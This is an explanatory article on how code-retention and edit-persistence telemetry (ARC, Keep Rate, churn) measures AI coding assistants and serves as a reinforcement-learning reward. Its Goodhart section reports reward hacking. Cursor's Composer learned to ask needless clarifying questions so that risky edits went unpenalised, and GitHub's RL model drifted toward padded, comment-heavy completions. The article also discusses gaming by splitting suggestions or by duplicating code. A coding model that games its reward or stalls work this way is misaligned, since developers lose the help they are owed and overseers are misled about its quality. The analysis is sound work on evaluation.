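# Edit persistence and code retention as training signals for AI coding assistants

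## What edit persistence and code retention measure

An AI coding assistant uses a large language model to write or change source code, either by predicting what the developer will type next or by carrying out a written instruction. Edit persistence and code retention describe how much of its output stays in the developer's files. Edit persistence is whether an accepted suggestion is still in the file, unchanged or mostly unchanged, after a fixed interval. Code retention is a general term for measures of the share of AI-written characters or lines still present when the interval ends. The interval can be half a minute or several months.

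Companies that sell assistants compute these figures from telemetry, the usage data that an editor sends back to its maker. They use the figures to compare models and, in some cases, to train them. Deleting a suggestion is a kind of judgement on it, so companies can get feedback without asking developers for it. How useful that feedback is depends a good deal on what the software counted and when.

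Assistants deliver code in several ways. GitHub Copilot began with "ghost text", which inserts code at the cursor, then added suggestions for edits near the cursor, and later for edits anywhere in the file (Duvvur, Mittal and Simmonds, 2026, *Building Long-Distance Next Edit Suggestions*). An agent takes an instruction, plans the work and edits several files over many steps, often without asking the developer to approve each change.

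### From suggestion to surviving code

*Productivity Assessment of Neural Code Completion* (Ziegler, Kalliamvakou and colleagues, 2022) describes the stages GitHub recorded for Copilot's ghost-text suggestions. The first is an opportunity, which occurs when the software uses heuristics to determine that a completion might be appropriate (the cursor is not in the middle of a word, for instance). Many opportunities produce no visible suggestion, because the developer keeps typing before the model responds or because the software withholds the completion. A suggestion that appears counts as shown, and one that the developer inserts into the file counts as accepted. The acceptance rate is the number of accepted suggestions divided by the number shown.

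Earlier work mostly stopped at acceptance. Ziegler and colleagues added checks 30, 120, 300 and 600 seconds later, reasoning that developers lose time both reading a wrong completion and deleting it. Edit persistence and accepted-and-retained characters are measured in this period, the first minutes in the editor.

The developer then commits the code, which saves a snapshot in version control, the system that stores a codebase's history. On most teams, the developer also opens a pull request, a proposal to add those commits to the shared code, and the team merges it when a colleague approves. Much of the code accepted from an assistant can be deleted before the merge. *GitHub Copilot activity breakdown*, a help page from the engineering metrics company Swarmia, warns that an engineer could accept 200 lines from Copilot while producing a 10-line pull request. Two other measures apply after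 the merge: churn, the share of new lines that someone soon reverts or rewrites, and post-merge survival, the time a line stays unmodified. Researchers compute both from version history, without data from the editor.

Counts drop sharply in the early stages between a chance to suggest code and code that is kept. Ziegler and colleagues studied 2,047 Copilot users over four weeks in early 2022. On average, a user had 13,085 opportunities for a suggestion, saw 1,872 suggestions and accepted 504. Of those 504, 329 were unchanged after 30 seconds and 241 after ten minutes. About a third of accepted suggestions had changed within the first 30 seconds, and about another sixth changed over the next nine and a half minutes. The figures come from an early model that mostly wrote short completions (around 50 characters per acceptance), so they are useful now for showing the pattern of decline, not for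 estimating present-day values.

Code written by agents may never go through an acceptance step. GitHub's *Lines of Code metrics* explains that Copilot's agent does not follow a "suggest then accept" flow, and its sample record shows 345 events in which the agent generated code, 2,342 lines added, 947 lines deleted, and zero acceptances. Manual commits are also becoming less common. According to The Pragmatic Engineer's *The Pulse*, the share of developers using the Cursor editor who let agents create commits without a manual step rose from 10 percent to around 40 percent in a single month. Acceptance rates are of little use under these conditions, but it is still possible to measure whether the code is there an hour later.

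### Definitions

The table sets the measures side by side in the order in which they apply.

| Measure | What it counts | Out of what | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acceptance rate | Suggestions accepted | Suggestions shown | At the moment of acceptance |
| Exact persistence | Accepted suggestions with no change at all | Suggestions accepted | 30 seconds to 10 minutes |
| Fuzzy persistence | Accepted suggestions with limited changes | Suggestions accepted | 30 seconds to 10 minutes |
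| Accepted-and-retained characters | Inserted characters still unmodified | Nothing (a plain count), or all characters inserted | 30 seconds to 15 minutes in VS Code |
| Keep Rate | Proposed changes still in the codebase | Changes the agent proposed | Fixed intervals, lengths unpublished |
| Churn | New lines reverted or rewritten | New lines | Days to weeks |
| Post-merge survival | Time until someone modifies a line | Each merged line | Up to months or years |

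A suggestion fails exact persistence if even one character is changed or one space is added. Fuzzy persistence allows small edits, since a long completion that needed two corrections may still have saved work. It uses the Levenshtein distance, the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn one text into another. Going from `max_len` to `max_length` takes three insertions, so the distance is 3. Ziegler and colleagues count a suggestion as mostly unchanged if the distance is below 33 percent. They do not say what the percentage is of, but the natural reading is the length of the suggestion. On that reading, a 200-character suggestion still counts as mostly unchanged after 65 substitutions, but not after 66.

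The edit distance measures how much the code's text changed, regardless of whether its meaning changed. Replacing `<` with `<=` may fix a serious bug at a distance of 1. Renaming a variable throughout a function may push the distance over the limit without changing the function's behaviour.

Accepted-and-retained characters, often shortened to ARC, is a count rather than a yes-or-no test. If a suggestion inserts N characters and R(t) of them are still unmodified at time t, its ARC at that time is R(t) and its retained share is R(t)/N. A model that doubles the length of its suggestions can raise ARC even if developers keep a smaller share of each one. GitHub's *The road to better completions*, which describes a custom Copilot model, presents ARC as showing how much of a suggestion stays in the final code instead of being "temporarily accepted and deleted later". It reports the improvement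 as a percentage but doesn't specify the denominator.

Keep Rate is Cursor's measure for agents. Heule and Katz, in *Continually improving our agent harness*, define it as the fraction of an agent's proposed code changes that remain in the user's codebase after fixed intervals of time. They have not published the intervals, or whether a "change" means a line, a block or a whole file. A change the user rejects immediately lowers Keep Rate, whereas persistence rates exclude rejected suggestions. Code that is later corrected also lowers it, even if the user has the agent make the correction, because Heule and Katz want to measure whether the agent's first version lasts.

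### The choice of denominator

The survival rate depends on which total the surviving suggestions are divided by and how strictly survival is defined. In the 2022 Copilot averages, 241 suggestions per user were unchanged after ten minutes, which is 48 percent of suggestions accepted, 13 percent of suggestions shown and just under 2 percent of opportunities. The fuzzy test raises the count to 382 and the percentages to 76, 20 and 3. So "three quarters of Copilot's suggestions survive" and "one in eight survives" could both describe the same developers in the same month.

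The averaging method also affects the result. Dividing the mean number of unchanged suggestions by the mean number accepted gives 48 percent. Ziegler and colleagues also calculated the ratio for each user and then averaged across users, which gives 46 percent. The first method gives heavy users more weight. The gap is small, but a company choosing between two models may be looking for a difference no larger than that.

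The right denominator depends on the purpose. Dividing by accepted suggestions isolates what happens after the developer accepts one, but an assistant can score well by showing almost nothing except safe completions. Dividing by shown suggestions penalises interrupting the developer with suggestions they reject. Dividing by opportunities to make a suggestion also penalises showing nothing, and Ziegler and colleagues call that version "efficiency".

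The persistence rate also depends on the unit counted. Suppose a developer accepts nine completions of 20 characters each and one function of 400 characters, then keeps the nine completions and deletes the function. Counted by suggestions, 90 percent persisted. Counted by characters, 180 of 580 persisted, or 31 percent. When lines are counted, changing one character marks the whole line as modified. Swarmia computes acceptance rates by both suggestions and lines, although its help page inverts the fraction for lines by putting suggested lines on top. The two rates will differ whenever developers accept long suggestions at a different rate from short ones.

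The measures can also change when the counting rules do. Until July 2026, the command-line version of Copilot always reported zero suggested lines, according to GitHub's *Improved accuracy and coverage in Copilot usage metrics reports* (2026), and only newer versions avoid counting an edit twice when it is both suggested and accepted. That release would have changed any ratio with suggested lines in the denominator, even if developers' code stayed the same.

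### How an editor follows inserted text

Persistence is complicated to measure because edits elsewhere in a file can shift the inserted code. If Copilot inserts a function at character 1,000 and the developer then adds a line at the top, the function begins later in the file. Software that went back to character 1,000 would find the wrong text.

An early version of Copilot dealt with this by searching the text around the insertion point. *copilot internals*, a programmer's reverse-engineered reading of the extension, found that it compared a window of that text with the original suggestion after 15 seconds, 30 seconds, and 2, 5 and 10 minutes. Copilot counted the suggestion as "still in code" if the distance between the two, measured in whole words, was less than half the suggestion's size. This method takes little compute and tolerates substantial edits. Its threshold and unit differ from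 those behind the 33 percent threshold that Ziegler and colleagues reported, so figures from the two methods are not comparable.

VS Code, Microsoft's open-source editor, has a more exact method, and anyone can read it. Microsoft's *Moves ARC telemetry tracking to core*, a change to the editor's source code, contains a small component that attaches a label to the characters a suggestion inserted and then updates that record with every later edit. It works roughly as follows:

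1. When the developer accepts a suggestion, the editor strips off any text at its beginning or end that was already in the file, and marks the rest as tracked.
2. Each time the file changes afterwards, the editor marks the new edit as untracked and combines it with the existing record, which yields one description of both edits together.
3. It then splits that description, throws away the untracked part and keeps the tracked part, with its position brought up to date.
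4. At each reading it adds up the lengths of the tracked pieces. The sum is the ARC.

Suppose the suggestion inserted 200 characters at position 1,000. The developer adds a 50-character line at the top of the file, which moves the tracked text to position 1,050 without changing its length. The developer then deletes 30 characters from inside it, which leaves 170 tracked characters. Finally, the developer types 10 new characters into the middle, which splits the tracked text into two pieces that still total 170 characters.

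Because of that last step, insertions never lower the ARC. If a developer wraps every second expression in a missing safety check, the whole suggestion still counts as retained, even though the developer has corrected it heavily. The Levenshtein distance would rise with each added character. But cutting a function and pasting it lower down counts as a deletion followed by an ordinary user edit, so the ARC falls to zero even though every character is still in the file.

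The editor takes readings at 30, 120, 300, 600 and 900 seconds, then stops tracking the suggestion. If it unloads the file sooner, it cancels the remaining readings, so data is missing when developers finish quickly and close the file. Each reading also includes a flag for whether the developer has since switched to another branch (a parallel version of the codebase), because switching can replace the file's whole contents. According to a comment in the code, such readings "should probably be ignored".

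This version tracks only fully accepted inline suggestions that arrive as a single piece, not edits from the chat panel. Navigara's *Aaron Munger*, a page that collects one developer's commit messages, lists a later change that suggests Microsoft has extended retained-character tracking to files that agents edit.

The same code contains a longer-running tracker, which counts how many of a file's changed characters came from AI features, the user or other tools. It resets at every commit and branch change, and after ten hours at the latest. Even this longer count therefore ends at about the point where the version history begins, and nothing in this code links a particular suggestion to what later happens to the resulting lines.

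### A worked example

A developer accepts a 200-character suggestion. Two minutes and ten seconds later, she replaces 40 of the characters with 40 others. Fifteen minutes and ten seconds after accepting the suggestion, she deletes all of it. The Keep Rate column is based on the assumptions that an agent proposed the same text, that Cursor counts in characters, and that it takes readings at these times, none of which is known.

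| Time after acceptance | Exact persistence | Levenshtein distance | Fuzzy persistence | ARC | Retained share | Keep Rate (assumed) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 seconds | Yes | 0 (0%) | Yes | 200 | 100% | 100% |
| 2 minutes | Yes | 0 (0%) | Yes | 200 | 100% | 100% |
| 5 minutes | No | 40 (20%) | Yes | 160 | 80% | 80% |
| 10 minutes | No | 40 (20%) | Yes | 160 | 80% | 80% |

The distance of 40 assumes that no shorter sequence of edits turns the old text into the new one. It could be slightly lower if some of the new characters happen to match their neighbours. Even at 40, or 20 percent, the distance is well under the limit.

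All of these readings come before the deletion. VS Code takes an additional one at fifteen minutes, ten seconds before the deletion, and again records 160 characters. The telemetry therefore permanently shows this suggestion as a modest success: accepted, mostly unchanged and four fifths retained. A Keep Rate with a one-hour interval would be zero, and a check at the next commit would give the same result if the developer commits that afternoon.

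Counting intact lines instead of characters can give a different result, even before the deletion. If the suggestion was five lines of 40 characters and the developer rewrote one line, four of the five lines are intact at five minutes, the same 80 percent as before. If she instead changed eight characters in each line, no line is intact, although the ARC is still 160.

### Later costs, proxies and rewards

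Some problems with code appear only after the editor's last measurement. Churn is the first sign of them. Analysts often measure it over two weeks, though *Agent-Generated Code Churns Faster* (2026) also gives figures at three days. Duplication is code that repeats what the codebase already had and could have reused. It can sit untouched for years, and then anyone who fixes one copy has to fix all the others. Rework is the later effort of correcting or rewriting code that the team had treated as finished. A team can keep nearly all of an assistant's output for ten minutes and still have any of these problems later.

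Companies want an assistant to be useful to developers, but no telemetry records usefulness directly, so they measure retention as a proxy for it. One common use of a proxy is to compare two versions of a product in an A/B test, where a company gives each version to a different group of users over the same period. Another is to train a model by reinforcement learning, where a scoring rule assigns each of the model's outputs a number called the reward, and training makes outputs with high rewards more likely. If the reward is retention, the model learns to write code that stays in the codebase, whether or not it stays because it is useful.

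The usual warning here is Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure ceases to be a good measure when it becomes a target. Ziegler and colleagues give an example for acceptance rate. Suppose a tool splits every suggestion in half and shows the second half only after the developer accepts the first. If developers used to accept 27 suggestions out of 100, they will now accept 54 halves and still reject 73. The acceptance rate rises from 27 to 43 percent, even though the same code ends up in their files.

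This trick affects each retention measure differently. Suppose the 200-character suggestion arrives as two halves of 100 characters, and all 40 changed characters fall in the second half. At five minutes, exact persistence rises from zero out of one to one out of two. Fuzzy persistence falls from one out of one to one out of two, because 40 changes in 100 characters exceed the 33 percent limit. The ARC stays at 160.

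## What surviving code can reveal about its quality

An edit can outlast the measurement period because it is good or because nobody has looked at it closely, and the telemetry is the same either way. How much retention reveals about quality depends on how often developers inspect the code, how soon they find its faults, and how much code they delete for unrelated reasons. A simple probability model shows how these factors interact.

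### A model of inspection

A developer who removes an edit because of a fault has to look at it, notice the fault and fix it before the period, or window, ends. Developers also remove edits because plans change: a customer drops a feature, say, or the developer was only trying out an idea. The model has four quantities:

- q is the share of edits that are faulty.
- i is the chance that someone inspects a given edit within the window.
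- d is the chance that a person who inspects a faulty edit notices the fault and fixes it within the window.
- u is the chance that someone removes the edit within the window for reasons unrelated to quality.

If these are independent of each other, then

retention = (1 − u) × (1 − q × i × d).

The model is crude. In it, a fix always removes the whole edit, and developers inspect sound and faulty edits equally often and never delete a sound edit by mistake.

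Take 1,000 edits and suppose that inspection always leads to a fix (d = 1) and that plans never change (u = 0).

| Faulty edits | Share inspected | Faulty edits removed | Retention | Faulty edits remaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 80% | 240 | 76% | 60 |
| 300 | 40% | 120 | 88% | 180 |
| 150 | 80% | 120 | 88% | 30 |

The code is the same in the first two rows, but developers inspect half as much of it in the second, so retention rises from 76 to 88 percent while the number of remaining faults triples. In the third row, developers inspect as much as in the first, but the assistant makes half as many mistakes, and retention is again 88 percent. A company that sees the same rise can't tell from retention alone whether its model has improved or its users are checking less.

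An A/B test solves part of this problem. If a company randomly assigns developers to two models and both groups inspect equally often, the model with fewer faults will have the higher expected retention. The difference is still harder to detect when developers inspect fewer edits. Cutting the faulty edits from 300 to 250 raises retention by 4 points at 80 percent inspection but only 2 points at 40 percent, and the company needs more than twice as many edits to detect the smaller gap.

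The test can give the wrong result if the model affects how often people inspect its code. Suppose a new model makes 400 faulty edits per 1,000, but its code looks so tidy that developers inspect only 40 percent of it. They remove 160 faulty edits, so retention is 84 percent. That is higher than the old model's 76 percent, even though the new model leaves 240 faulty edits in the codebase instead of 60.

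Some signs suggest that inspection is falling. The Pragmatic Engineer describes the jump in agent commits without a manual step as developers no longer personally checking the code. The figure doesn't establish that, because a developer can read the changes after the agent commits them. The newsletter also notes that the jump coincided with the release of two new models, Anthropic's Opus 4.7 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Developers may be inspecting less because the code has fewer problems to find, in which case i and q have both fallen and both have raised retention.

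The amount of code to inspect has grown too. Cursor reports on its *Insights Lab* page that AI edits per developer have nearly tripled since the first week of January and that the median pull request has more than doubled in size. Unless developers now spend nearly three times as long reading, each edit gets less attention.

### The case for the signal

A removal can be strong evidence of a fault. In the earlier example, 300 of 1,000 edits are faulty and developers inspect 80 percent. If changes of plan also lead developers to remove a tenth of all edits, they remove 316 in total, of which 246 are faulty. A removed edit then has a 78 percent chance of being faulty, compared with 30 percent for an edit picked at random. At 40 percent inspection, the chance is still 66 percent.

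Survival becomes weaker evidence of quality as the inspection rate falls. If 30 percent of edits are faulty at the start, 8 percent of the surviving edits are faulty when 80 percent are inspected. That share rises to 20 percent at 40 percent inspection and 28 percent at 10 percent inspection, where survival is almost no evidence of an edit's quality.

Retention also has a clear advantage over acceptance. Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues (2022), in *Reading Between the Lines*, asked 21 programmers to watch recordings of their own Copilot sessions and label what they were doing at each point. One label was for accepting a suggestion without fully verifying it and planning to check it later. Programmers may do this because the editor shows a pending suggestion in a single colour, and accepting it turns on the highlighting that makes code easier to read. When suggestions arrive one line at a time,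 they may also accept several before judging them together. In these cases acceptance hardly reflects a judgement, and a deletion a minute later is much better evidence of what the programmer thought of the code. The study used the August 2022 version of Copilot, but the reasoning applies to any tool whose suggestions people accept before they finish reading them.

The telemetry in the same study did not record checking. Copilot logged when it showed a suggestion and when the programmer accepted, rejected or browsed suggestions. Checking happens between those events, so Mozannar and colleagues had to ask the programmers about it. A company that wants to know i would have to do something similar, or estimate it from indirect signs such as how long a file stays open.

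Retention also has the advantage of coming from real users. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes how Cursor trains its coding model, Composer, partly on users' reactions. Developers usually train coding models in simulated environments, which reproduce a programmer's computer fairly well, but the programmer is much harder to simulate. Learning from actual users avoids the errors a simulated user would introduce. Measuring retention also takes none of the users' time, since they would delete bad code anyway. A company could pay experts to review edits instead, but they could hardly review everything its users do.

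Jackson and colleagues add that it is harder to satisfy people trying to get work done than to pass a benchmark. In the inspection model, this is true only of people who inspect the code.

### Choosing the window

Checking whether code survives after only a short time misses many faults that developers haven't found yet. Waiting longer catches more of them, but it also counts more deletions unrelated to quality and delays the feedback.

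Suppose, for illustration, that developers find and remove every faulty edit, after one day on average, and that changes of plan lead them to remove edits of either kind after 30 days on average. If both kinds of removal happen at constant rates, the share of sound edits still in the code after t days is e^(−t/30), and the share of faulty edits is e^(−t/30) × e^(−t). The gap between these shares shows how well survival separates sound code from faulty code.

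| Window | Sound edits surviving | Faulty edits surviving | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 100.0% | 99.3% | 0.7 |
| 1 hour | 99.9% | 95.8% | 4.1 |
| 1 day | 96.7% | 35.6% | 61.1 |
| 3.4 days | 89.3% | 3.0% | 86.3 |
| 30 days | 36.8% | 0.0% | 36.8 |
| 90 days | 5.0% | 0.0% | 5.0 |

The gap is widest at 3.4 days. In general, if developers find faults at rate μ and unrelated changes remove edits at rate λ, the best window is ln(1 + μ/λ)/μ. That window would be about two weeks if developers took an average of ten days to find a fault, and between six and seven hours if they took an average of one hour.

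Faults in code surface at different rates. A misspelled variable name may stop the program at once, while a mistake in handling leap years can go unnoticed until the next leap year. Measuring retention over a single window therefore catches some kinds of fault and misses others, probably those that are hardest to notice.

How long a company can wait depends on what it uses the figure for. A company comparing two models can wait a week. Cursor needs results sooner for training because it wants on-policy data, meaning edits written by the same version of the model that it is updating. Jackson and colleagues say that Composer usually gets a user's feedback within an hour of suggesting an edit, and that Cursor can release a new version as often as every five hours. With a 3.4-day window, 16 newer versions could come out before the result for an edit arrived. Jackson and colleagues warn that training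 on edits from old versions makes learning harder and raises the risk of pushing a behaviour past the point where it helps.

Jackson and colleagues expect feedback to become slower anyway as agents take on longer tasks. Users will respond less often, but each response should be more informative because they will be judging finished work. The researchers give no figures on how late users find faults, so it is difficult to say how much an hour's feedback leaves out.

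### Duplication, deletion and length

Some flaws in code give a developer no reason to remove it, no matter how long retention is tracked. Suppose a codebase already has a 400-character function that formats prices, and a developer asks for prices on a new page. One agent adds a 30-character call to the existing function, while another writes a new 400-character function that does the same thing. Both pages work, and the developer keeps both edits.

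Each edit has a retained share of 100 percent. The copy scores 400 on ARC and the reuse scores 30. But the copy is the worse edit because it leaves the company with two functions to maintain.

In the inspection model, d is close to zero for duplication. The new function works, and a reader would notice the problem only if they knew about the original, which may be in a file that the edit didn't change. A copy may even be safer in the short term, because it keeps working when somebody changes the original. If so, training on retention would mildly favour copying even when the score is a rate.

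Counting retained characters also undervalues deletions. An edit that only removes dead code inserts no characters, so its ARC is zero and its retained share is undefined, because it is zero divided by zero. Refactoring, which restructures code without changing what it does, gets no credit for the code it removes. If an agent replaces five copies of the price function with one function and five calls, deleting 2,000 characters and inserting 550, it can get credit for at most the 550. If an assistant wrote the five copies recently enough that the editor is still tracking them, the refactoring also reduces their retained characters to zero. Keep Rate could treat a deletion as a change that is either kept or reverted, but Cursor has not said whether it does.

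The choice between counts and rates matters most for the size of edits. Suppose a 40-character edit has a 95 percent chance of surviving whole, and a 400-character edit has a 50 percent chance. The short edit has the higher persistence rate, but its expected ARC is 38, compared with 200 for the long one. An assistant can therefore raise its rate by making small, safe changes, or raise its count by writing more.

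GitHub has described both tendencies in Copilot. Its engineers concluded that focusing on acceptance rate could favour large numbers of short, simple suggestions, so they began to optimise for ARC and other measures as well. An early version of the new model, trained with reinforcement learning, then wrote completions that were too long and full of comments, although GitHub does not say that ARC was the reward. Looking at a rate and a count together makes either tendency easier to spot. It doesn't help detect duplication, because the copied function scores at least as well as the reused one on both measures.

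### When a short-term measure can stand for a long-term outcome

Medical researchers have a similar problem when they can't wait for survival figures, so they judge a cancer drug by a short-term measure, such as tumour size, which they call a surrogate. *The Surrogate Index* (Athey, Chetty and colleagues, 2025) sets out conditions under which one or more surrogates can stand in for a much later outcome.

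For coding assistants, the treatment would be a new model and the surrogate would be retention after an hour. The long-term outcome could be the hours of maintenance that the code needs over the next year. The company runs an experiment in which it sees the model and the retention. It also has older data in which it sees retention and maintenance. To combine the two, it needs three assumptions:

1. **Unconfoundedness.** Within the experiment, nothing that affects the results also determines who gets the new model, once the company accounts for what it knew beforehand (the programming language, for instance). Random assignment takes care of this.
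2. **Surrogacy.** Once the company knows an edit's retention and that background information, knowing which model wrote the edit gives no further help in predicting maintenance.
3. **Comparability.** A given level of retention goes with the same amount of maintenance in the experiment as it did in the older data.

If all three assumptions hold, the company can use the older data to predict maintenance from retention, then compare the two models' average predictions. This prediction is called the surrogate index. In the simplest case, if each extra point of retention was associated with half an hour less maintenance per thousand lines in the older data, a model that raises retention by 2 points should reduce maintenance by an hour per thousand lines.

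The method can work well, as Athey and colleagues found when they tested it on a job-training programme in Riverside, California. The programme raised employment by an average of 6.4 percentage points over nine years. The average effect in the first six quarters was 11.7 points, so assuming that it would last would have overestimated the benefit by more than 80 percent. A surrogate index built from those six quarters gave a nine-year estimate of 6.1 points, while one built from the first quarter alone gave 1.1. The six-quarter index used data on employment, earnings and welfare payments, a much fuller record than whether some code was still there after an hour.

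*Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020) found a similar contrast for revenue. After the first month, estimates from a surrogate index were indistinguishable from those based on actual revenue over 18 months, but a policy that directly maximised revenue over the first one to six months did not detectably beat the status quo. This matters for retention because companies generally report raw retention without estimating what it predicts.

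Duplication violates the surrogacy assumption because it can change maintenance time without changing retention. Suppose two models both have 88 percent retention, but one reuses existing functions and the other copies them. The first model's code needs 10 hours of maintenance per thousand lines, and the second's needs 14. A retention-based index would predict no difference in maintenance time, but the real difference is 4 hours per thousand lines. Athey and colleagues derive a formula for this error, which multiplies the part of the treatment effect that does not pass through the surrogate by a weight. The weight depends on how well the surrogate predicts which treatment was received. If retention has the same distribution for both models, it doesn't help predict which model was used, so the weight is 1 and the error is the full 4 hours.

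A company could also add a measure of duplication to the index. Athey and colleagues recommend using several surrogates for a similar reason. In their example, clicks predict purchases for informative advertisements but not for clickbait, and adding the time people spend on the seller's website reduces the error. Each additional measure can account for an effect the index would otherwise miss, but only if someone has thought to include it.

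When developers inspect a smaller share of edits, retention rates can no longer be compared with earlier ones. In the earlier table, 88 percent retention corresponded to 30 remaining faults at one level of inspection and 180 at another. If an index were fitted to data from years when developers checked 80 percent of edits, a rise in retention from 76 to 88 percent would be interpreted as a halving of the fault rate, even if developers were just checking fewer edits.

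*Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) explains that surrogacy also fails when something unobserved affects both the short-term measure and the long-term outcome. A team's carefulness is an obvious candidate. Careful teams probably delete more of what an assistant writes, and their code is probably cheaper to maintain. If the older data comes from many teams, it could therefore link low retention to low maintenance costs, even if better edits raise retention within every team.

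Online platforms have long experience of how often short-term results mislead in practice. Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating for the Long Term*, report on a workshop of 26 experts, most of whom thought it rare for a change to help in the short run and harm in the long run, or the reverse. They cite an analysis of 200 A/B tests at Netflix, in which the two-week results would have led to the same launch decision as the two-month results 95 percent of the time.

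One exception they list is changes to the quality of content. Facebook turned off some of its quality filters, including those against clickbait, for a random group of users. After a month, the group was more active by most measures, but after two years it was less active. Maintainability seems closer to this case than to the ordinary ones, since people respond to the immediate result and discover the quality later. That is an analogy, though, and the evidence comes from platforms such as social media, search and travel booking.

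Sigerson and colleagues also point out that a permanent change to a product keeps affecting people after the experiment ends, which violates the classical surrogacy assumption. A new coding model would keep adding code every day, and a tenth copy of a function causes more trouble than a second. The experts agreed that validating a surrogate requires at least some long experiments. For retention, that would mean following a sample of edits from the editor into the version history and recording what happened to them over a year.

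### Goodhart's law

So far the company has only measured retention. Selecting or training models on it may change how retention relates to quality. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways this happens, and each has a counterpart here.

Regressional Goodhart, the mildest kind, comes from noise. If a company tests twenty versions of an agent and releases the one with the highest Keep Rate, it has probably picked one that was partly lucky. If luck accounts for half of the variance in scores between versions, and both luck and quality follow a bell curve, a version that scores 2 points above average is really about 1 point better than average. *Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”* objects that this hardly seems to be what the original law was about. The winner is indeed still the best choice on the evidence, and the only harm is that the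 improvement is smaller than its score suggested.

Noise does more damage when extreme values are common. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) shows that if the errors follow a power law with a thicker tail than the goal's, results among the top scorers get worse as scores rise. A retained share can't exceed 100 percent, which limits how far any one edit can distort an average. Character counts have no such limit, so a few heavy users could determine which model has the higher total. Usage is very uneven. According to The Pragmatic Engineer, the median Cursor user generates about 700 lines a week, while the top 1 percent generate 30,000 to 40,000.

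Extremal Goodhart occurs when a measure moves into a range where its old relationship with the goal no longer holds. When retention is 60 percent, developers are evidently deleting a lot of code, and a rise to 70 percent may well mean fewer faults. But a rise from 97 to 99 percent could mean that the last few developers who were checking the code have stopped, and a company relying on the earlier relationship would mistake this for an improvement in quality.

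In causal Goodhart, someone raises the measure in a way that doesn't advance the goal, such as splitting each suggestion in half to raise the acceptance rate. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) describes a case in which longer answers tend to be better because informative answers are long, but selecting for length makes answers longer without improving them. Counting retained characters has the same weakness. An assistant that knows more about a task may write more code that survives, but making an assistant write more code doesn't teach it anything about the task.

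The last variant, adversarial Goodhart, involves an agent with its own goals. What Manheim and Garrabrant call the cobra effect is the form that fits reinforcement learning. It is named after a story about colonial India, in which the authorities paid for dead cobras and people began to breed them. When a company rewards a model for retained edits, training reinforces any behavior that raises the reward, including changes in behavior the company had assumed would stay fixed. For example, Composer learned to ask clarifying questions when an edit was risky, because it wasn't penalized for code it didn't write.

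Jackson and colleagues caught that behaviour by monitoring how often Composer made edits, and they changed the reward. They argue that each attempt by a model to game its score amounts to a bug report, because real users object. That may work for an agent that keeps asking questions, because anyone using it will notice, but a developer is much less likely to complain about a second price function that works.

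## Whether persistence matches what developers find useful

GitHub tested early on whether the developers who kept the most of Copilot's suggestions also found it most helpful. Ziegler and colleagues studied early-2022 telemetry from 2,047 people who had answered a survey emailed to 17,420 users of Copilot's free technical preview. Respondents rated twelve statements, such as "I complete tasks faster when using GitHub Copilot", from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The researchers averaged each person's answers to measure perceived productivity.

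Acceptance rate predicted perceived productivity best, with a correlation of 0.24, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 means a perfect positive one. Every persistence measure was a weaker predictor, and measures with longer windows generally did worse than those with shorter ones.

| Correlation with perceived productivity | 30 seconds | 2 minutes | 5 minutes | 10 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
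| Mostly unchanged, out of suggestions shown | 0.23 | 0.23 | 0.22 | 0.22 |
| Unchanged, out of suggestions shown | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.19 | 0.17 |
| Mostly unchanged, out of suggestions accepted | 0.07 | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| Unchanged, out of suggestions accepted | 0.06 | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.00 |

Each figure comes from nearly 1,800 respondents, so its margin of error is about 0.05 either way. That makes the gap between 0.24 and 0.23 too small to read much into, unlike the gap between 0.24 and 0.07.

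The measures in the first two rows look almost as good as acceptance rate because they include it. If Copilot shows a developer 100 suggestions and she accepts 30 and keeps 15, she has kept 15 percent of those shown, which is her acceptance rate (30 percent) multiplied by her persistence rate (50 percent). Dividing by accepted suggestions instead removes the acceptance rate, and the result barely correlates with how productive developers felt.

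Ziegler and colleagues also tested whether adding persistence to acceptance rate improves the prediction. The 30-second persistence rates made no statistically significant difference, while the number of suggestions shown per hour helped slightly. None of these measures predicts people's scores well. Acceptance rate has a correlation of 0.24 with the scores, so it accounts for about 6 percent of their variation.

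### Why longer windows did worse

Ziegler and colleagues suggest that some time after a developer accepts a completion, it becomes "simply part of the code", and the developer no longer attributes changes in it to Copilot. If so, measuring persistence over a longer window mostly adds edits unrelated to the suggestion.

The timing of edits suggests that developers mostly react to a Copilot suggestion early. Of the suggestions still unchanged at 30 seconds, developers changed roughly 8 percent a minute until two minutes, 3 percent a minute between two and five minutes, and under 2 percent a minute between five and ten. The rate was still falling at ten minutes, so the figures don't show a clear point when developers began treating Copilot's code like any other code.

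Small edits also explain most of the drop in the correlations. When persistence is measured as a share of suggestions shown, the exact measure's correlation falls from 0.21 to 0.17 as the window lengthens, but the correlation for the fuzzy measure, which ignores small edits, only falls from 0.23 to 0.22. A developer who renames a variable six minutes after accepting a function probably isn't objecting to the function.

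The explanation doesn't account for the low correlations at 30 seconds. An edit made that soon is very likely a response to the suggestion, yet the share of accepted suggestions that lasted 30 seconds had a correlation of only 0.06 or 0.07 with perceived productivity.

This fits better with another of their explanations, that a suggestion can help as a template to tinker with even if little of it survives. They quote a post by a programmer who was impressed by Copilot while writing a function to evaluate polynomials. Copilot filled in a working version, but the programmer wanted to use Horner's method, so they deleted the code and typed a new function name that included "horner". Copilot then wrote what they wanted, with one small error. If the programmer had accepted both suggestions and fixed the error straight away, both would have counted as failures under exact persistence.

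A more direct test would compare accepted code with lines the developer typed nearby. If developers edit both at the same rate after a few minutes, they are treating the accepted code like the rest of the file. Ziegler and colleagues tracked only the completions, so their data can't be used to make this comparison.

### Perceived productivity as a yardstick

Ziegler and colleagues acknowledge that feeling productive is different from being productive. They cite a small experiment in which developers liked Copilot but didn't finish their tasks measurably faster than with an older completion tool.

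The survey also measured usefulness through statements about speed, frustration, mental effort, learning and staying in the flow of work. One statement is about whether Copilot makes the developer's code better, but none covers how much of that code needed fixing later. Respondents could hardly have known about problems that take months to appear anyway. A persistence measure could therefore predict maintenance work very well and still have no correlation with these answers.

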